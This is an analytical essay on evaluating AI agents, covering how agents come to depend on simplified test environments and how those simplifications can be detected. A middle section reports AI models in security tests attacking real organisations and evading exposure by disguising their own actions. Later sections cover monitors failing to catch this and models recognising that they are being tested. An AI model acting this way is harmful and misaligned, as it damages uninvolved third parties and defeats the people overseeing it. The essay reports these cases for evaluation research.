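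The team's own small experiments come closer to showing reliance. One used MiniCAGE, a simulated company network of 13 computers in which a defending agent and an attacker take turns. The defender normally moves first, and its best possible score is zero. An agent trained this way averaged −17.2, but it averaged −72.7 when the attacker moved first.

A comparison agent trained with the attacker moving first scored −15.8 under that order. Moving second is therefore no harder for the agent, and the loss of 55.5 points is very probably due to reliance on the order of turns. Real attackers don't take turns. Randomising the order during training brought the score to −28.4 when the attacker moved first, and lowered it by less than 3 points under the usual order.

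Changing the attacker gave a less one-sided result. An agent trained against an attacker that heads straight for the most important server scored −19.0 against it, and −104.1 against one that tries to take over the whole network on the way. A comparison agent trained against the second attacker scored −61.0. About half of the 85-point loss therefore comes from a harder opponent, and the other half from reliance on the familiar one:

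85.1 = 42.0 + 43.1

Both experiments stayed inside the simulator. McFadden and colleagues advise researchers to train and test in the most realistic environment feasible, and Brooks gave robot builders similar advice. Several tests in 2026 showed what can go wrong when the environment is unrealistic and the agent is good at breaking into computers.

### Exercises with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes tests that were meant to be isolated. In each exercise, a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. It did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the exercises.

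Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before the registry removed it about an hour later. One of those systems leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

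In the sixth run, an internal research model lost its target machine when it shut down on schedule. The model searched for the machine and broke into neighbouring systems that belonged to someone else.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic later found another incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so an evaluator who runs a few dozen tests would probably never see one.

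### AISI's 122 runs

AISI gave its agents internet access intentionally, a difference that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also points out. AISI tested seven models on two ranges, in 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

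In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

These people acted as defenders, which a practice network may lack. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The realistic setting therefore showed AISI how the agent responds to being caught, which an undefended range could not have done.

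It is harder to say how often agents would behave this way, because the task was difficult and, in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. Agents also went beyond the intended task in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior.

The runs weren't independent, either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind. Resetting a closed range after every run removes such traces, but an evaluator can't do that on the internet. Nine runs out of 43 may therefore reflect fewer than nine separate decisions to leave the exercise.

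### What the agents took their situation to be

These agents may have carried over the assumption from sealed exercises that everything within reach is a legitimate target. An agent that relied on this assumption would be harmless in a sealed test only because its actions there couldn't affect anyone.

Anthropic gave a similar explanation in July, saying its models had mistaken real systems for part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew that claim as too strong because the claim had relied on the models' stated beliefs. By then, the company had replayed parts of the runs many times, changing the evidence shown to the model to see whether its actions changed. The results differed between models.

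Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but assumed the company was part of the task because the model could reach it and the name matched. It wrongly believed it had permission, and it went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided that it was in a complete replica. It stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When the researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and always stopped when they inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real. This is the best evidence that an agent continued an attack because it believed it was in a simulation.

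Mythos 5 also kept stating that it was in a simulation, but its behaviour fits that explanation less well. The researchers replayed the run from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. That share should have fallen if the model had gone ahead only because it thought nobody could be hurt.

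When told plainly that it had reached the public internet, Mythos 5 abandoned its original route in every replay, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. So its view of the situation had some influence on what it did, but strong hints weren't enough to stop it.

Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5 also continued because of its own recent actions. A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next action, and in 40% when it came three steps earlier. An agent could tend to continue what it has been doing even if it had never practised on a sealed network.

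These replays are also limited because they began partway through a run, often after the model had already done something harmful, and because another Claude model made up the computer's responses in the longer ones.

AISI says the evidence so far is mixed on what its agents believed. In its technical report, quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026), AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The agent also seems to have mistaken the open-source project for something connected with its task.

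The reports therefore don't establish that an assumption learned in sealed exercises carried over to the live internet. Even the research model's belief that it was in a replica may have come simply from its instructions, which wrongly said that it had no internet access. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a comparison agent trained in exercises where some reachable systems belong to outsiders and are off limits. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but found no single cause, and the bias didn't become more common during training.

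### Brooks's advice when outsiders pay

Brooks could put his robots in occupied offices early because a small robot's mistakes did little damage and affected nothing outside the building. An evaluator who connects a capable agent to the internet can't confine its mistakes that way, and some of them harm organisations that never agreed to take part.

Testing early makes this worse. Anthropic explains that safety tests happen before release because nobody yet knows what the model can do. Developers therefore run the first realistic test when they understand the agent least, and in security work they often remove its safeguards as well. Brooks's earliest tests, by contrast, were his safest because his first robots could do very little.

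These security tests were also unrealistic in that AISI and Anthropic switched off filters that come with the released products, so that they could measure the models' full capabilities. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. The events are a warning about how to run such tests, but they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would attack someone.

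### Realism behind a barrier

Evaluators can argue that a test can be both realistic and contained. AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools, which doesn't require access to the whole internet. It is now building finer network controls into its ranges, like those it already used in all its other evaluations. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved within its rules. Anthropic believes its own incidents wouldn't have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

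This reply is strong for incidents that began with an open connection, but weaker for agents that can break out of an isolated environment. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that several of its models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Monitoring is difficult too, because an agent doing a security exercise properly looks like an attacker. Irregular says that existing tools flag much of this legitimate activity. Anthropic tested a newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

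Even in a perfectly sealed range, a model's behavior may not show how it would act on live systems. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The two newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The test therefore can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet.

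A sealed range also needs substitutes for the people who stopped the agents in July. Developers could add a simulated maintainer to review the agent's code, but the language models that played shop customers were much more polite and cooperative than real customers, so a simulated maintainer might approve code that the real one refused.

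## How to detect reliance before release

A team may know that its test environment leaves something out, such as a maintainer who rejects bad code, without knowing whether its agent depends on the omission. The methods from the earlier cases fit together into a procedure for finding out before release:

1. List the simplifications in the test environment.
2. Remove them one at a time, keeping the correct answer the same.
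3. Remove them in combination.
4. Build a comparison agent where possible.
5. Randomise the features that have to stay.
6. Read the records of failures and of suspiciously good results.
7. Run matched trials in the setting of use.
8. Release the agent in stages, with conditions for stopping.

The steps are ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive. Steps 2 to 5 cover only the simplifications on the team's list, while the last three can also reveal ones nobody had noticed.

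### Listing the simplifications

Before making the list, the team has to decide what it is testing. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, distinguish a test of a language model from a test of a complete agent, which also includes the prompts, the memory and the software that handles errors. Suppose the model inside a booking assistant gives up after a timeout, but the software around it automatically tries again. Only the model relies on the site never failing, and the problem would return if the team used the same model in a product without the retry software.

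Liu and colleagues' scheme gives the team four places to look: what the agent observes, what it can do, how the environment responds, and what the scoring counts. Fault reports from existing products supply details that a designer might not imagine. In one report that Zhou and colleagues used for their tool-use tests, two servers had registered tools under the same name, which froze the program that called them. In another, a program had no default time limit and could wait forever for a slow reply.

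No team can be sure that its list is complete, a problem that Jakobi also faced with his robot simulators.

### Removing one simplification at a time

For each item on the list, the team runs a removal test with the same agent and the same tasks. Liu and colleagues recommend adding noise to what the agent reads while leaving the correct action unchanged. If a customer asks for a flight to "Lodnon", the right booking is still a flight to London. But a typo that turns 15 May into 16 May changes the right booking, so the agent's "failure" would not be evidence of reliance.

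*AndroidReality* (2026) applies this rule to agents that operate mobile phones. It keeps the tasks and automatic success check of AndroidWorld, an existing test, and adds one fixed disturbance to each task. All eight agents faced the same pairs of task and disturbance, so their scores are comparable. The design is less useful for comparing kinds of disturbance, since one kind may happen to be paired with harder tasks. Testing every kind of disturbance on every task avoids this problem but takes many more runs.

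The team should also check that the change had its intended effect. When Zhou and colleagues asked language models to add typos to requests, the stronger models tended to correct them silently or refuse, so the researchers used an older model. They also report that decoy tools sometimes made the right tool easier for a few of the largest models to identify.

A removal test can show that an agent does worse without a simplification, but not whether the agent relied on it or the task just became harder. It can also miss small drops or raise false alarms. In Zhou and colleagues' results, typos and rewordings lowered each model's score by less than 5 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so for any single model the entire drop could be due to chance. A team that runs 22 removal tests at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm even if its agent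 relies on none of the simplifications. Repeating the worrying tests on new tasks would catch most of these false alarms.

### Removing several at once

An agent may cope with each change separately and fail when two occur together. Suppose a booking assistant retries after a timeout and succeeds. In another test, it correctly chooses the current booking tool over an obsolete one with a similar name. When a test includes both changes, it may take the timeout as a sign that it chose the wrong tool and switch to the obsolete one.

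Testing every combination is rarely possible. Zhou and colleagues tested 22 disturbances one at a time, and combining them would give 231 pairs and more than four million combinations of all sizes. A sensible team starts with conditions that often occur together in use. For example, on the evening before a holiday, the airline's site is slow and customers write hurried messages.

Even a large set of combinations covers only the changes someone chose to test. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that no finite set of disturbances can show that an agent will cope with every setting.

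### Comparison agents and randomisation

A comparison agent developed without the simplification shows how much of a loss comes from added difficulty, as it did for the navigation agents that slid along walls. It has to match the original agent in everything else, including the training method. Zhou and colleagues tested two small agents trained on clean tool-use data. When tools failed, the one trained by trial and reward lost 31.5 points, and the one trained by copying examples lost 57.7. A team that had given only one of them varied data and then compared the two could have mistaken a 26-point effect of the training method for an effect of the data.

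Many companies rent a model and can't train another version. They can still add a retry routine or a new instruction and run the failed tasks again. If the agent now succeeds, the tasks were possible under the harder conditions. That is evidence of reliance, although it doesn't measure how much of the original drop in performance was due to reliance.

Some features can't be removed from the test. A simulated website must take some time to respond, and a simulated floor must have some friction. The team can vary these values from run to run and see whether success depends on a particular one. An assistant that books reliably when pages load within two seconds but fails when they take five depends on fast pages.

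Randomisation during training also partly protects an agent against changes in features that nobody varied. Zhou and colleagues trained an agent on disturbed requests and decoy tools, then tested it on misleading labels about a tool's price or speed. It scored 23.0%, compared with 18.8% for the agent with clean training. When they included misleading labels in a training set of the same size, the score rose to 30.3%. So about a third of the improvement over clean training came without any practice on the labels, and the rest required the researchers to anticipate them.

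Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, add that randomisation supports conclusions only about the range of conditions the developer tested. Testing an agent with delays of one to ten seconds does not show how it would handle an hour-long outage. Randomisation also cannot expose an agent's dependence on a feature that stayed the same in every run.

### Reading what the agent did

Two agents with similar scores can fail for different reasons and so need different remedies. In tests where the first tool call always failed, Zhou and colleagues' agent with clean training failed 808 times, and the comparison agent with varied training failed 702 times. With varied training, runs without a second call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong second calls rose from 428 to about 462. Varied training had mostly reduced giving up, so a developer who wants further improvement should look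 at why the second call is wrong.

Good results deserve the same attention, because an agent may have found a route to the answer that won't exist in real use. Anthropic describes such a check in a revision to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results. An improved search of the records from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the live web, found 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The agents still got 8 of the 11 right, so the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

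So the agents had used a leak in 11 cases but had needed it in at most three. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have overestimated their reliance on leaks. For the single-agent version of the test, Anthropic did mark three other answers wrong without rerunning them.

Reading records of an agent's runs can reveal shortcuts that nobody anticipated. It is a less reliable way to learn why the agent took a shortcut, because the agent's stated reasons may differ from the real cause.

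### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether success falls from 80% to 70% when it removes a simplification. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop (the power). If each condition gets its own set of tasks, the number needed per condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

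The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle part measures how much the two scores vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the difference between them. The team therefore needs about 290 runs per condition, or 580 in total. Distinguishing 80% from 75% would take about 1,090 per condition.

Paired trials can need fewer. The team runs each task once with the simplification and once without it, so one condition can't get harder tasks by luck. If D is the share of tasks whose result changes between the two runs, the number of tasks is approximately

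n = 7.84 × (D − 0.1²) ÷ 0.1²

where 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. If 15% of tasks go from success to failure and 5% go the other way, D is 0.20 and the team needs about 150 tasks, or 300 runs. Pairing saves nothing if an agent's two results on the same task are unrelated. D is then 0.38, and the formula gives 290 again.

These numbers are practical in a simulator but often not outside it. Kadian and colleagues needed about 40 hours to do 405 runs on a real robot, only 45 per agent.

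### Lights that passed in simulation

Running matched trials in the test environment and in the setting where the agent will be used checks the environment itself, including parts that the team never thought to list. The most careful recent example is *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, August 2026), which compared SimuHome, a simulator for smart-home agents, with a real home that had ordinary smart lights.

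The researchers ran the same fixed sequences of commands in both places. In each trial, they checked the result a set time after the command, sometimes only 0.05 seconds later. The home's software reported whether the light was on or off, and a camera recorded the light's actual state.

Before using the camera, the researchers tested it by taking five frames with the light on and five with it off. They used it only if the difference in brightness was large compared with the variation between frames. They excluded two early sessions, one at dusk and one at midday, because daylight had spoiled them. Neither an agent's own report nor the software it controls can provide an independent check of this kind.

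All 240 single-light trials passed in the simulator. The table shows how often the same trials failed in the real home, depending on what the researchers checked.

| Check | Failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| When the system reported the command complete | 240 |
| State reported by the software at the set moment | 20 |
| Light seen by the camera at the set moment | 42 |
| Final state, after the light had settled | 0 |

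Every light eventually responded correctly. The 42 failures the camera recorded were all lights still on when checked within a quarter of a second of a command to switch them off. The complete failure in the first row was also due to timing. In a later experiment with an agent, Zhan and colleagues traced it to a reading taken before the software had updated.

They define the false clearance risk as the chance that a trial fails in the real setting, given that it passed in the simulator:

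false clearance risk = 42 ÷ 240 = 17.5%

The 17.5% is a share of the 240 single-light trials with a usable camera reading, not of the 1,070 comparisons in the wider study, which include other checks and devices. It is an average over the mix of commands and delays that the researchers chose. The rate was zero for commands to switch on and higher than 17.5% for commands to switch off that the researchers checked quickly.

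Zhan and colleagues used lights because mistakes with lights are harmless, and a lamp that goes off a fifth of a second late hardly matters. They had in mind devices such as a heater on a smart plug, where an agent may act on the software's report before the heater has responded. All 240 final states were correct, so their results don't suggest that a heater would stay on.

These trials also don't show that an agent relied on anything, because fixed commands controlled the lights. The fault was in the measurement, because a simulator that treats switching off as instantaneous can't represent the delay. In 32 further trials, an agent chose the commands, and the camera recorded 12 failures of the same kind. Finding out whether an agent relies on instant responses would require comparing it with one that waits and checks again.

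### What 240 clean trials prove

If an event never happens in 240 independent trials, its true rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate p at which 240 clean trials would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 240 = 1.25%

SimuHome's 240 clean trials therefore support a failure rate below about 1.25% for such trials in SimuHome. In the real home, the failure rate measured by camera was 14 times that limit. Running 24,000 clean trials would lower the limit for SimuHome to about 0.0125%, but it would not change how slowly the lights in the real home respond.

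A second simulator didn't help either. When Zhan and colleagues compared it with SimuHome on 160 of the trials, the two gave the same result on every trial that both could evaluate. The second simulator couldn't represent delays as short as 0.05 seconds, so it couldn't evaluate 40 of the trials. Requiring both simulators to agree reduced the false clearance risk from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because it excluded those 40 trials.

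By the standard formula, 42 failures in 240 physical trials are compatible with a true rate of about 13 to 23%, but only for that home under those conditions. Zhan and colleagues warn that repeated trials in one place don't count as independent deployments. At two other sites, an office and a second home, they found no failures in the software's reports or the final states in 200 trials. The equipment there waited for the device to confirm a change before reporting it. The cameras couldn't time events shorter than a second, so the brief delays went unchecked.

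Zhan and colleagues handle such cases with a rule that has three outcomes. The evaluator clears a result if good physical evidence supports the simulator's pass, abstains if the evidence isn't good enough, and escalates if trials that passed in simulation fail in the real setting. For the lights in the first home, the evaluator clears the final state and escalates the quick check by camera. At the other two sites, the evaluator has to abstain on the quick check. The evaluator also reports how many trials fell into each group, because leaving out the difficult cases without saying so would make agreement look almost perfect.

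The researchers also tried to predict which passes would fail. They estimated the risk for each kind of check and command from earlier trials, fixed those estimates, and tested them on a lamp that a door sensor switched on and off. In all 11 sessions, the estimates did better than a simple average for each type of connection. But in seven of the eight later sessions, a table of each device's measured delays did even better. A team with steady conditions and known devices may need only that table.

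### Why keep the controlled tests

Zhu and colleagues use the example of a wind tunnel to explain why simulation is still useful, even if physical trials can overturn 240 simulated passes. Engineers who compare two wings keep the airflow and the mounting the same, so they can attribute a difference in lift to the wings, although the result doesn't guarantee how either wing will perform in a storm.

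Live tests make it harder to tell why an agent failed. An agent that searches the live web may fail because a page has disappeared since the previous run. BrowseComp has this problem, and a later version, BrowseComp-Plus, gives every agent the same fixed collection of documents. To learn whether an agent relies on stable search results, an evaluator would have to run it under both conditions and compare the results.

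Zhu and colleagues call controlled and live evaluations "complementary evidence", and the smart-home study supports this view. The physical trials showed that quick checks fail. A controlled test could then add a delay to the simulated lights, change nothing else, and show which agents can handle it. Researchers could repeat this test thousands of times, including with simulated heaters and ovens, which nobody should test by trial and error in an occupied house.

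### Six conditions for a claim about use

Even with all this evidence, a team can claim too much. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo of Fujitsu Research of Europe set out six kinds of assumption that connect a test result to a claim about use. The table explains each one and applies it to the booking assistant.

| Condition | What the team must establish | Question for the booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
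| Fidelity | Which parts of the real setting the test reproduces | Does the test site time out as the real one does? |
| Coverage | Which events and attacks the runs included | Did any customer change a date halfway through? |
| Observability | What the records can't show | Do the logs show that the airline issued the ticket? |
| Containment | What limits harm during the test | Can the assistant charge a real card? |
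| Transfer | Why the results should hold in use | Do matched real bookings give similar results? |
| Governance | Who reviews the evidence and how it affects the decision | Who sees the failed runs and can delay the release? |

To judge how well a claim meets such conditions, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo grade the evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong on up to 15 more detailed points. The claim as a whole gets the lowest grade among the points it needs. In one of their examples, an agent does well on WebArena and ToolSandbox, two tests with realistic websites and tools. The evidence may get strong grades for complete records and runs that are easy to repeat. But if nobody has tested whether permission checks would restrain the agent on real accounts, that evidence is absent, and so is support for the claim that the agent can safely use them, no matter how many more runs succeed.

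The team can narrow the claim to what the test supports, for example that the agent completes these tasks with test accounts. Or it can add a safeguard, such as a limit on payments, and claim only that losses will stay below the limit. The team then needs evidence that the safeguard works even when the agent misbehaves.

Applying the rule requires someone to judge which points a claim needs, and a team in a hurry could leave out the weakest one. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo forbid dropping a point merely because its grade is inconvenient, but they graded their own examples and report no test of whether other reviewers would agree. The grades don't measure the probability of harm. The rule is most useful for deciding which evidence to collect next.

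### Releasing in stages

Some simplifications become visible only when real customers use the agent. In a staged release, the team gives the agent real work in steps, each with limited permissions and a condition for moving to the next. A booking assistant might first draft bookings for staff to check, then make refundable bookings on its own, and only later handle any ticket a customer asks for. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo advise the team to state at each step which assumption it is testing and which new controls limit the consequences.

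The team should set the stopping condition before it sees any results. Suppose it expects 90% success and would find 80% unacceptable. It could allow the assistant 100 bookings and stop if 16 or more fail. An assistant that succeeds 90% of the time would trigger this rule by chance about 4% of the time, compared with about 87% for one that succeeds 80% of the time. For serious harm, such as charging the wrong person's card, the team should stop after a single case.

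The stopping mechanism has to work even when the agent malfunctions. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo describe a robot whose stop command waits in the same blocked queue as its other messages, and they recommend an emergency stop that is independent of the robot's controller. For a software agent, the equivalent is a person who can cancel its access to accounts without relying on the agent to act.

If one booking in 1,000 goes badly wrong, a stage of 100 bookings has about a 90% chance of including no such failure. The limits on each stage are also simplifications. When staff approve every booking, the assistant may do well only because staff catch its mistakes, as people did when a shop agent agreed to sell MacBooks for $5. The team needs to record what the assistant would have done without the approval. Early customers may also be unusually patient, so a good result with 100 volunteers doesn't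 show how the assistant will do with everyone else.

### Agents that recognise a test

The procedure assumes that an agent behaves the same way whether or not it is in a test, but some language models can tell when they are being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, it relies on a simplification that may affect every test the team runs.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, including chats and longer agent sessions. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about whether each one came from a test. The researchers calculated how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A model that guesses would score 0.5, and one that recognizes tests perfectly would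 score 1.

The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each of the three commercial developers' models, the newest scored highest. Models released since then may do better.

Part of each score may come from the choice of records. Chats made up 76% of the test records and 56% of the real ones, so a rule that called every chat a test would score about 0.60. The highest scores are too far above that for the mix of chats and agent sessions to explain them. The models also reacted to writing style. In a separate experiment, all six rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models. Li and colleagues make only a small adjustment for style.

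Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their scores measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted or whether doing so changes their behaviour. The evidence on whether it changes behaviour is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Covert behaviour became more common when they suppressed reasoning about being tested and less common when they added it. This works like a removal test, with the model's awareness of the test as the simplification.

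*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Abdelnabi and Salem found that the size and even the direction of the effect of test awareness differ between models. A model may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, as Claude Opus 5 did in the simulated security test.

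Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about tests isn't a dependable check. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its tests and treats the count as a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 calls the model's awareness of tests "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 openly remarks on being tested significantly more than earlier models did. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, in at least one case an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

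An agent's suspicion that it is being tested is a more serious problem in tests for deception, sabotage or unauthorised access, where the evaluator wants to rely on the agent's good behaviour during the test. It matters less for a booking assistant, which has little reason to book worse flights in real use, and a wrong date is a mistake whether or not the assistant suspects a test.

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, generate a new model's responses in realistic conversations before release and count how often it misbehaves. These counts gave useful estimates of misbehaviour after release. The method also kept models' awareness of being tested much closer to its level in real use than traditional tests did. It also worked when it started from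 public collections of chats, so outside researchers could use it without a company's private records.

The method is harder to apply to an agent because a stored conversation contains only the results of the old agent's actions. If the new agent opens a different file or calls a different tool, somebody has to simulate the response, which reintroduces simplifications that the team must list and test.
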